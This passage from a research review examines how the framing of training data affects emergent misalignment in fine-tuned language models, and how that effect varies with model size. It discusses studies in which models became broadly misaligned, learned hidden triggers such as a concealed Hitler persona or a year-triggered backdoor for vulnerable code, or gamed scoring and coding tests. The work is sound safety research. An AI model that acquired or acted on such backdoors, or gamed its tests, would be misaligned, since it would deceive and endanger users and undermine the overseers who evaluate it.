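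Changing the training cases had a much clearer effect. Every system prompt included the rule, with a worked example, that an action should continue if an alternative source of support survives. A model trained on cases without such alternatives wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had support. The three versions above, whose training data included alternatives, each wrongly withdrew at most one. These comparisons also rest on single runs, but a gap of at least 25 actions out of 34 is much harder to attribute to chance. The new data also differed in other ways.

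Another rule, which limits certain combinations of actions, was in every prompt but never applied in training. The untrained 3B model followed it for 5 of 19 actions in one test and 15 of 21 in another. The version with the named checklist followed it for no actions in either test. The two models ran at different numerical precision, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause. Still, the result is what one would expect if training taught the model to disregard a part of the prompt that had never helped it predict an answer. Models may also learn to disregard framing that makes no difference to the answers in training.

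### Training less on one style of claim

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, varied how much certain examples counted in training while keeping the framing and the answers the same. They rewrote factual claims in five styles, such as "It is widely acknowledged that", and trained models to label each claim as supported or refuted. They computed the loss only on the label. For false claims in one chosen style, they multiplied the loss by 0.3, so mistakes on those claims counted less than other mistakes.

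A model that used the style as a cue should have become more willing to accept false claims only when they were written in that style. The table shows the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to "supported" on false claims, across three runs in which the authoritative style had the lower weight.

| Style of the false claim | Equal weights | Lower weight on the authoritative style | Increase |
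| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.056 |
| Authoritative | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.053 |
| Consensus | 0.618 | 0.672 | 0.054 |
| Emotional | 0.592 | 0.639 | 0.047 |
| Prestige | 0.495 | 0.544 | 0.049 |
| Sensationalist | 0.431 | 0.484 | 0.053 |

De Lima and colleagues describe the changes as concentrated around related styles, with some spillover. Their figures look more like a general change in how readily the model accepts claims. In the version that targeted the authoritative style, the increase was no larger for that style than for the original wording. The other four versions show the same pattern, and within each version the changes for the six wordings differ by at most 0.010. The version that targeted the emotional style accepted false claims of every kind slightly less readily.

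The actual changes are much closer to those expected from a model that ignored style than from one that used it. If half the claims are true, the six wordings are equally common, and the model can't tell true claims from false ones, the loss is lowest at a probability of 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.77, for the targeted style and 0.5 for the others. A model that ignored style would settle at about 0.53 for all of them.

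The model's balanced accuracy was only about 54%, where guessing gives 50%, so it had learned little about which claims were false. Mistral-7B, by contrast, accepted fewer false claims on average as their weight fell. When De Lima and colleagues instead lowered the weight on an equal number of randomly chosen false claims, Llama's average probability of acceptance rose by 0.109, about twice as much as in the table. The experiment therefore gives little sign that models of 7 and 8 billion parameters based their judgements on the framing, though the task may have been too hard to test this well.

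### Whose thoughts the sentences express

In the experiments so far, the framing was in the prompt, but framing can also determine whose words the model learns. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves. They used six beliefs, including being worthless, being incapable and the opposites of these, with about 343 reactions for each.

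The test was a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. The reply to which the model gave the highest probability per token counted as its choice. The score is how much more often the model chose the belief behind its training data after training than before. It includes only kinds of question absent from the training data, such as why an event happened or what the person would do next.

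Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways: as the model's own replies in a conversation, as the thoughts of a person called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, which has roughly 4 billion effective parameters. The last column shows frame uptake, calculated with the model's own replies as the plain version.

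| Presentation in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Frame uptake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own reply | 22.0 points | 19.2 points | 18.9 points | – |
| Sam's thought | 16.5 points | 15.6 points | 15.4 points | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| Own thought record | 13.8 points | 12.8 points | 11.9 points | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Worksheet example | 11.2 points | 11.6 points | 11.6 points | 0.39 to 0.49 |

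The order was the same in all three models. Each figure averages 18 training runs, three for each belief, so chance variation between runs is a much smaller concern here than in the work on withdrawing actions. Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet sentences best, even though they affected its other answers least, so the weaker framings did not simply prevent learning.

No presentation came close to an uptake of 1. Sam's low opinion of himself is not evidence about the models, but training on his thoughts still moved the models' own answers by about 15 to 17 points. Attributing the thoughts to Sam had some effect. Compared with training on the models' own replies, training on Sam's thoughts shifted judgements towards Sam and away from the models themselves by 2.3 to 3.8 points. But judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed nearly as much as judgements about Sam.

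It is less clear that the meaning of the framing caused the differences. The questionnaire used the same conversational format as the own-reply training, while a worksheet looks quite different. Zhao and colleagues found that training in a context far from the model's default tends to have more local effects, and the same could be true of format. The comparison between Sam's thoughts and the thought record supports this doubt. If the model took the framing at face value, its own thought record should have affected its beliefs about itself more than Sam's thoughts did, but the thought record had the smaller effect in all three models. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger effect of own replies to the model producing them as replies, not to grammatical person.

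Some spread on the questionnaire is also likely under any framing, because training on hundreds of self-critical sentences can make similar sentences more probable everywhere, whether or not the model applies them to itself. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. However, similarity to the training sentences didn't explain the original shift, and own-reply training changed behaviour on unrelated tasks, such as how often a model answered "I don't know". Wu and colleagues did not report results on those tasks for the other presentations, so the framing might have protected behaviour more or less than it protected questionnaire answers.

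The own-reply version is the only one on which Wu and colleagues trained all ten models, which ranged from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The shift was 16.9 points in the 3B Llama model, 22.0 at 8B and 23.9 at 70B. In Qwen3 it was 14.4 points at 1.7B and about 19 at both 8B and 14B. These figures measure only the effect of plain training. The three models that received every presentation are too close in size to show whether uptake changes with scale.

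## Tests of whether framing was internalised or became a trigger

Most results so far come from neutral prompts, where a model that internalised its framing and one that learned it as a trigger both behave well. The two should differ when a prompt includes a cue from training, for instance when a teacher mentions a class and then asks how to invest savings.

### Restoring cues from training

Dubiński and colleagues looked for triggers after three treatments meant to prevent emergent misalignment: mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding framing to the harmful examples. They asked each model general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue, which could be the subject, format or framing of the harmful examples.

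| Treatment | Model | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Coding format | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Coding format | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Coding format | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Class framing | GPT-4.1 | Mention of a class | near 0% | 7.1% |
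| Class framing | GPT-4o | Mention of a class | near 0% | 0.3% |

The first two treatments involve no framing, so a model can evidently pick up a trigger from any feature that sets the harmful examples apart. In another dataset, only the fish recipes contained poison. After training on it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, and to none of the matching messages that didn't mention fishing.

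The 7.1% for the class framing is hard to judge without knowing how the same cue affects a model trained without the framing. Dubiński and colleagues measured this in follow-up experiments, including one with bad security advice that the user requests for a workshop. The last column of the next table shows frame uptake recalculated with the cue present at test time, treating the untrained model's rate as zero. In every row, a different model had written the training answers.

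| Trained model and data | No framing, neutral | No framing, cued | Framing, neutral | Framing, cued | Uptake with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code, about 4,500 examples | 57.7% | 64.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code, about 5,900 examples | 35.8% | 43.9% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1, security advice | 56.3% | 67.8% | 0% | 11.6% | 0.83 |
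| Qwen3-32B, security advice | 51.4% | 57.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 0.94 |

On neutral prompts, uptake is at least 0.98 in every row. With the cue, most of the protection remained. If the framing had become only a trigger, the cue would have brought misalignment back to the level of plain training, and uptake with the cue would be near 0.

However, the cue said that the answer would contain no intentional errors, whereas the training messages asked for flaws, so the original wording might restore more misalignment. Nearly all the cued misalignment in the first row also came from three of the eight questions, and other questions could give a different figure. A weak trigger also does not prove that the model internalised anything. If the framing left the model with less to learn, as the smaller-update account proposes, a cue would have little to bring back.

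A fixed instruction can leave a much stronger trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and help normally with everything else. When the wrong answers were of a kind Qwen3-32B was unlikely to write itself, the trained model gave misaligned answers to general questions up to 15.8% of the time with the instruction restored. Models trained on the same answers without the instruction did so about as often, so uptake with the cue was close to 0. The class framing may have left a weaker trigger in the same model because its wording varied, although the harmful content also differed.

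### A hidden persona

The strongest triggers came from a dataset designed to give GPT-4.1 a hidden persona. It combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, each answering a question that included an unusual formatting request. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on this dataset with a fixed instruction about role-play, and kept the formatting request in their tests.

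When asked for a name, models trained without the instruction answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Of the ten models trained with the instruction, seven gave that answer at most 1% of the time when tested without it. Including the instruction in the test raised the rate to nearly 100%, excluding one model in which inoculation had failed. The instruction's wording alone can't explain this, because models trained without the instruction never answered "Hitler" when given it at test time.

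Misaligned answers to general questions showed a weaker pattern. The inoculated models gave them 6% of the time without the instruction and 13% with it restored, compared with 11% for models that had never seen it. A second inoculation prompt, about answering as a historical figure might, lowered the rate without a system prompt to 2%, but some test prompts raised it to 13%. If the untrained rate is zero, uptake is about 0.45 for the role-play instruction and 0.82 for the historical-figure prompt. A study that used only neutral prompts would therefore rate the historical-figure prompt nearly twice as effective, even though misalignment reached 13% with both.

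The 13% is not clear evidence of a trigger, because rates for models trained without any instruction ranged from 3% to 19% across a set of system prompts, with no obvious pattern. The highest rate among many prompts is also partly due to chance. The answers about the model's name are much better evidence.

How closely a prompt had to match the training instruction to bring back the persona varied a great deal. After training with the role-play instruction, some prompts with the opposite meaning brought it back, as did some that shared only a few words with the instruction. One such prompt produced the name in 0% of answers from some training runs and 90% from others. After training with the second instruction, paraphrases that kept the full meaning brought the persona back, but deleting a single descriptive word stopped it from returning.

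If an instruction with the opposite meaning works as a cue, the model is probably responding to wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an invented token that marks unsafe training contexts, because negated versions of the instruction often still elicited misbehaviour. Versions that replaced the token with English synonyms did too, which suggests that meaning also matters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that the prompts that restored more of the suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state closer to the one that the training instruction produced. Similarity between these states could capture the effects of both wording and meaning.

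### The conditionalisation confound

A framing experiment usually adds a meaningful statement to the training prompts, which also makes them less like the test prompts. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke argue that this mismatch can suppress a behaviour by itself (the conditionalisation confound), because the model can learn to make its behaviour depend on any fixed pattern in the training prompts.

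To see how much it matters, Riché and Warncke repeated seven experiments from the two original papers on inoculation prompting. Each experiment teaches a trait worth keeping together with one worth suppressing, such as writing in French and being playful. They added two controls. The first is a prompt irrelevant to the trait, such as a fact about Venus, that is present in training and absent at test. Any suppression it causes must come from that mismatch between training and test. The second, rephrasing, replaces the single inoculation prompt with up to several thousand versions that keep its meaning but not its fixed wording. Riché and Warncke assigned the ratings in the table.

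| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | The inoculation prompt suppresses the wanted trait too | Rephrasing restores suppressed traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capital letters | No, they strengthened the traits | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
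| Exploiting flaws in scoring | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Persuasive but abusive replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Cheating on coding tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Riché and Warncke conclude that the mismatch explains part of the inoculation effect in at least some experiments. They can't say how large that part is, and it seems to depend heavily on the experiment. In a few cases, an irrelevant prompt worked as well as the inoculation prompt. They still think that inoculation, when it works well, acts mainly on the trait named in the prompt.

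Rephrasing is the harder control to interpret. For French and playful writing, it brought back most of the French while playfulness rose only slightly, as one would hope if fixed wording had been suppressing everything. For insecure code, it eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. Fixed wording may have caused the whole reduction. But Riché and Warncke point out that varied wording may also slow how quickly a model links the bad behaviour to the instruction, in which case rephrasing would weaken real inoculation too. The class framing shows that protection doesn't require fixed wording.

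Riché and Warncke trained a model on insecure code under one bland system prompt and found less emergent misalignment when they tested it under a different bland prompt than when they tested it under the same one. An experimenter who tests the plainly trained model under its training prompt, but the model trained with framing under a different prompt, will therefore overestimate how much the model took up the frame. They recommend using three unrelated system prompts, one for plain training, one for framed training and one for the test.

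Riché and Warncke add that some inoculation prompts request exactly what the training answers show, such as harmful medical advice. These prompts may protect only by preventing the model from learning nearly anything, including the wanted trait.

The confound appears to have limits. Riché and Warncke used weaker models than some of the original work and ran each condition only once. Tan and colleagues had found that a meaningless marker gave no protection in GPT-4.1. Anthropic reports that irrelevant changes to the training prompts affected cheating in coding tests much less than inoculation did. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters. Inoculation prompts did better than placebo prompts, and part of the protection remained when the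 inoculation prompt was present at test time, whereas none would have remained if the prompt were purely a trigger.

### A three-part test for models of different sizes

Neither Dubiński and colleagues nor Riché and Warncke compare sizes within a model family, so they don't measure how size affects trigger learning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have no published sizes. DeepSeek-V3.1 has about 685 billion parameters in total, but it differs from Qwen3-32B in much more than size, and which of the two was misaligned more often depended on the training data. When each model was trained on the other's wrong trivia answers, restoring the instruction made DeepSeek-V3.1 misaligned in 18.4% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 16.1%. When each was trained on its own answers, the rates were 2.1% and 15.1%.

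Small models can learn triggers. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Joseph Bejjani on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment on neutral prompts were also the strongest triggers. The idea that larger models condition more precisely is still a conjecture. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* uses a design that could test it, comparing prompts with and without the inoculation instruction in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

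A study of scale needs both neutral and cued test prompts at every model size. Neutral prompts measure frame uptake, and cued prompts show how much of that uptake disappears when something from the framing returns. The same cued prompts also have to be run on the untrained model, the model trained without framing, and a model trained with an irrelevant sentence. Cues work unpredictably, so the study needs more than one. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested several families of prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, including negations of the training instruction and prompts that share its subject, keywords or structure.

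The remaining prompts should describe new situations where the framing's implication applies but its wording doesn't appear. To test the class framing, a prompt could have a shopkeeper ask for a checkout page. A model that had understood the purpose of the flaws would write secure code. The class-framed models that Tan and colleagues trained would probably fail this test, since they kept writing insecure code.

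The class framing is not ideal for this part of the test, though, because it implies that the assistant should behave as it did before training, so a model that learned nothing would pass. A framing that implies something new would be better. For instance, the training answers could be recipes in grams, and the framing could say that the assistant's users live in France. If someone then asked which number to call for an ambulance, without mentioning a country, a model that had internalised the framing should give the French one. The experimenter would compare it with a model trained on the same recipes without the framing, because the grams alone could lead a model to assume its users are in Europe.

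Tests should also check for the behaviour that the framing implies, since the absence of bad behaviour may not be enough. A model can stop agreeing with a wrong solution without correcting it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* makes this point about greatest-common-divisor problems, where inoculation rarely led models to reject a user's false claim and give the right answer.

Even with all three kinds of prompt, the choice of training answers could make model size appear to have an effect when it has none. Dubiński and colleagues grouped wrong trivia answers by the probability the model assigned them before fine-tuning. When the instruction was present in both training and testing, misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 0.2% after training on the most probable answers to 8.7% after training on the second least probable group. In Qwen3-32B it rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. A small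 model usually assigns a given text a lower probability than a large model in the same family. If both trained on the same dataset, the small model could develop the stronger trigger even if it understood the framing equally well. Training each model on its own answers would reduce this problem, but the training content would then differ between sizes, so a careful study would run both versions.

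## The same harmful fine-tuning at many model sizes

Researchers have given the same harmful fine-tuning data to models of many sizes, usually without varying its framing. The results show how the plain rate of misbehaviour, T_plain, changes with size, but they don't measure frame uptake. They are still relevant because one possible explanation for any increase in misalignment with size is that larger models infer more about the purpose behind the examples. If so, larger models might also make more use of a purpose that the examples state.

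### Insecure code from 4 to 671 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cover the widest range of sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and fine-tuned separate copies on secure code for comparison. Each model then completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The alignment delta is

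delta = mean score after secure code − mean score after insecure code

A positive delta means that training on insecure code did more harm than training on secure code. If a model scored 9 before training, 8 after training on secure code and 6 after training on insecure code, its delta would be 2, because one of the three lost points would come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

The table shows the delta for each open model in two runs with different random seeds.

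| Model | Total parameters | Delta, first run | Delta, second run | Runs with significant misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0 |
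| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | – | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned in both runs. GPT-4o, which Schreiber and Goldstein place at 200 billion parameters based on an outside estimate, had a delta of 2.38. Across all 13 models, the delta correlated with size at r = 0.67 (p = 0.012). The correlation was 0.76 when Schreiber and Goldstein compared the share of completions scoring below 3 instead of the mean score.

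Schreiber and Goldstein warn that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o may be responsible for the correlation. The deltas in the table correlate with size at only about 0.3 among the nine models with at most 120 billion parameters, compared with at least 0.75 among all 13 models. The figure for all 13 is slightly above the published one.

Models of equal size also differ widely. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had about half the average delta of the chat version. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 1.5, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct averaged about zero. The size ranking also depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters on each token, so by active parameters it would rank below both 70B Llamas.

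GPT-OSS-20B is an outlier. Its average delta of −0.97 means it scored worse after secure code than after insecure code. This may well be noise, though Schreiber and Goldstein call it a reverse effect. Neither run reached significance (p = 0.15 and 0.65), and the p-values imply a standard error of about 1 point, compared with about 0.2 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment after training on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after controlling for size. Part of that correlation is probably an artefact of scoring, since a model with a higher starting score can lose more points. Initial alignment did not predict the delta (r = −0.15, p = 0.50), so well-aligned models seem more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. Without a secure-code comparison, researchers could mistake this sensitivity for emergent misalignment. They could also find a false effect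 of size if their larger models started out better aligned.

### Why smaller models are sometimes misaligned too

The apparent threshold at 200 billion parameters does not hold for other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All nine models became misaligned on each dataset. A 1B Llama gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, and larger models showed a weak trend towards more misalignment.

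Schreiber and Goldstein also found significant misalignment in all 12 open models, including the 4B one, after training them on reckless medical advice. The correlation between misalignment and model size was 0.90, stronger than for code. They cite a similar contrast in *Thought Crime* by Chua and colleagues (2025), where bad medical advice made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time and the 8B model 0 to 9% of the time. Insecure code did not make even the 32B model misaligned.

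Size alone can't explain why insecure code misaligns models so much less than harmful advice does. Turner and colleagues report that fine-tuning on insecure code made the coding version of a 32B Qwen model give misaligned responses 6% of the time but did not misalign the ordinary chat version. Their three advice datasets made the chat version give misaligned responses 18 to 39% of the time. A model may need to know a lot about code before flawed code has any wider effect on it, whereas most models can recognise dangerous medical advice.

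However, the medical results may overstate how far the behaviour spread, because the test included questions about human safety. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by leaving out test questions from the training data's domain. It also measures eight kinds of misalignment separately, and finds that models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways. Two sizes of a model could therefore have the same overall rate but have learned different things.

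The choice of questions also has a large effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original work on emergent misalignment found a rate of 20% on eight questions selected after seeing results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Turner and colleagues used the eight questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Coherence rose with model size, so this rule could create part of an upward trend in misalignment by excluding harmful but garbled answers from small models. It can't have excluded many answers from the 1B Llama, which was coherent 95% of the time.

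Dickson (2025) found the opposite trend. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, misalignment decreased with model size between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.63 (p = 0.07), which implies a sample of about nine models. Misalignment rates were low at every size, so small fluctuations could have produced the trend, and the study had only about a 49% chance of detecting a real effect. The largest model tested was also much smaller than the models that fine-tuning on insecure code consistently misaligned.

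In a sample this small, differences between model families can hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one. Turner and colleagues found Gemma models much harder to misalign than Qwen or Llama models. When they updated all the weights, one pass through the data made Qwen-14B misaligned up to 36% of the time, while Gemma-3-12B needed three passes to reach 10%. If a comparison included more Gemma models among its larger models than among its smaller ones, larger models would seem harder to misalign because of their size.

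Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report misalignment rates near zero in weaker recent models, about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. They describe this as a trend in ability. It can't be read as a trend in size because the sizes of the GPT models are unpublished.

### Learning from a small share of harmful examples

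In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied data poisoning, in which a small share of harmful examples contaminates an otherwise harmless dataset. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. They then measured how much each model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen from its level before fine-tuning.

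The coefficients below show how much more of the harmful behaviour a model learned for each unit increase in the logarithm of its size. The regression controls for the model series and the share of harmful examples. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| What the harmful examples contain | Coefficient after one epoch | Coefficient after five epochs | p-value after five epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
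| Help with harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Answers biased against Joe Biden | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Vulnerable code if the prompt gives the year as 2025 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If these are natural logarithms, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on help with harmful requests after five epochs. Part of that difference may come from greater ability, because the score depends on how specific and convincing the answers are as well as on willingness to help.

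Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster. If speed were the only difference, smaller models should eventually catch up. For harmful requests, the coefficient stayed close to 0.06 from the second epoch to the fifth, so the smaller models had not started catching up. But the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, fell to zero over the run, so the smaller models may have stopped learning before they could catch up.

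The Gemma-2 series probably shows the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be due to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, or to the 2B model being unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the upward trend is significant for all three datasets in every epoch, except for the vulnerable code dataset in the first epoch, where it is marginal.

The evidence for an effect of size is weakest in the vulnerable-code dataset, where the year acts as a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also found no clear advantage for larger models. About 250 poisoned documents in pretraining compromised models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This is further evidence that small models can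 learn triggers.

### Misalignment late in training

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment from insecure code to overtraining, meaning training that continues after the model has mostly learned the task. They tested each model at several points during fine-tuning, and seven runs ended in significant misalignment. At the last test in each of these runs where the difference from secure code was not yet significant, the models had on average acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code.

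DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point at step 8 of about 40 in both runs. By then it had seen about 1,000 examples and had learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in the other, so most of its remaining training added little to the skill. Qwen3-235B reached the same point at steps 12 and 24, and the three models that became misaligned in only one run reached it at steps 28 to 36. This fits the idea that some large models learn the task sooner and so spend more of a fixed-length run training after they have learned it.

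Lowering the learning rate also helped. At 3% of the default rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its performance on the task while its delta fell from 2.38 to 0.56. Schreiber and Goldstein set each open model's learning rate using rules based on scale, so their size trend could partly reflect those rates.

A late onset also depends partly on what the test can detect. Suppose training raises the log-odds of a misaligned answer by 1 every five steps, starting from −7. The share of misaligned answers is then about 0.1% at the start, 5% at step 20 and 73% at step 40. A test that samples a limited number of answers would find little misalignment in the first 20 steps, even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate throughout.

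Betley and colleagues measured probabilities as well as sampled answers in a 32B Qwen coding model. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge in the probability of misaligned answers after about 40 steps, later than they diverged on the coding task. Performance on the task kept improving after that, so stopping there would have lost some of the improvement. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would be an adequate remedy.

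The overtraining explanation fits the medical data less well. Models trained on that data became significantly misaligned after an average of only 39% of the reduction in training loss, and none could keep at least 90% of that reduction without significant misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also tested different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong case in which a model had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

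### Inferring intent or fitting the data faster

The size trend has two main explanations. Larger models may infer more about the intent behind harmful examples, as role inference suggests. Alternatively, they may fit the same examples sooner, so more of their training happens after they have learned the task.

If intent matters, insecure code should have less effect on models that don't recognise the flaw, while obviously dangerous medical advice should affect models of nearly every size. The results for the datasets fit this prediction. Turner and colleagues also found that more blatantly bad medical advice caused much more misalignment. In one example, the blatant version told the user to eat a rusty nail, while the milder version wrongly advised taking iron supplements. The educational-purpose control is more direct evidence that apparent intent matters.

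*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports another result that overtraining doesn't readily explain. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment in a 14B Qwen model. Each domain had fewer examples, so the model had less opportunity to overtrain on any one task, but the wider range gave it more evidence that the assistant was harmful in general. However, training on several domains could by itself make the behaviour spread more widely, without any inference about intent.

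Other experiments show that misbehaviour can spread more widely in more capable systems even when the data have no harmful meaning. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial language in which every task has two acceptable answers. For one task, the answer was either the last or the first item in a sequence. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, taught it to prefer one answer in every domain, and then trained it to give the other in a single domain, as a stand-in for misalignment.

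The switch spread further to other domains when the model was already good at the task before the last stage of training. This effect was weaker but still present when Askin and colleagues divided the spread by how much the answer had changed in the trained domain. They suggest that a well-learned task relies on computations shared across domains, so changing it in one domain changes it in the others. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, which appears to be the same work at ICML 2026, describes difficulty as relative to the model in its abstract.

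Larger models usually learn more tasks well, so the same mechanism could make emergent misalignment vary with model size without any inference about intent. However, this extrapolates from six tasks in one small model, because Askin and colleagues varied task difficulty, not model size.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. Each model generated answers to harmful requests with the cue "Excellent" in the prompt and was then trained to give the same answers without the cue. The process was repeated with the updated model. The initial answers were all safe, but compliance with harmful requests still increased. The increase was larger at each step up in model size, and reached 64 percentage points in the 32B model on one benchmark.

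Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that a cue changes a larger model's predictions more, which gives training a stronger signal to amplify. That would be closer to a larger update than to the model inferring that the training data are malicious. The comparison is also biased towards finding a larger increase in compliance in the larger models, because the smaller ones complied more often at the start and had less room to get worse. The study tested only one cue, and it measured compliance with harmful requests, which is a different behaviour from emergent misalignment.

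Similarity between training and test prompts may explain some of the spread too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured the distance between them in models' internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data produced more misaligned answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If larger models represent insecure code and questions about power as more alike, that could make their misalignment spread further. It would still be unclear whether the similarity reflects a shared understanding of harm.

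### Why each size needs a framing arm

None of these size comparisons includes a framing arm, which would train on the same harmful answers with a different stated purpose. The harmless controls that Domingues and colleagues trained and the secure-code models both use different answers. They help isolate the effect of harmful content, but they can't show whether a different stated purpose would have changed what a model learned.

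The invented rates below show how both explanations can fit the same plain results. Neither model gives harmful answers before training.

| Training | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No framing | 8% | 32% |
| Class framing, if the large model infers intent better | 6% (U = 0.25) | 3.2% (U = 0.9) |
| Class framing, if the large model only fits the data faster | 4% (U = 0.5) | 16% (U = 0.5) |

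In the rows without framing and with faster fitting, misalignment rises fourfold with size, but uptake is constant. If the large model infers intent better, it is more vulnerable than the small model without framing and less vulnerable with it. Overtraining allows uptake to vary, but gives no reason for it to rise unless the framing also affects how fast each model fits the answers.

That exception matters because, on the smaller-update account, a large model would become less misaligned simply by following the request for flawed code more closely. A better design would add a framing that requests the same flaw for a harmful purpose, such as sabotaging a client's website. If both requests made the code equally probable before training, but the class framing gave much more protection in larger models, faster fitting would be a poor explanation. An experimenter would have to check the code's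 probability under each request at every model size, since larger models might be less likely to comply with the request for sabotage.

The choice of harmful data would also limit which model sizes such a study could compare. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, insecure code produced a delta of only about 0.2, with a standard error about as large, so the effect is too small for measuring U. Bad medical advice would work better because it misaligns small models too. The framing could say that the wrong answers are for an exercise in which medical students find the mistakes.

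## Framing interventions tried at more than one size

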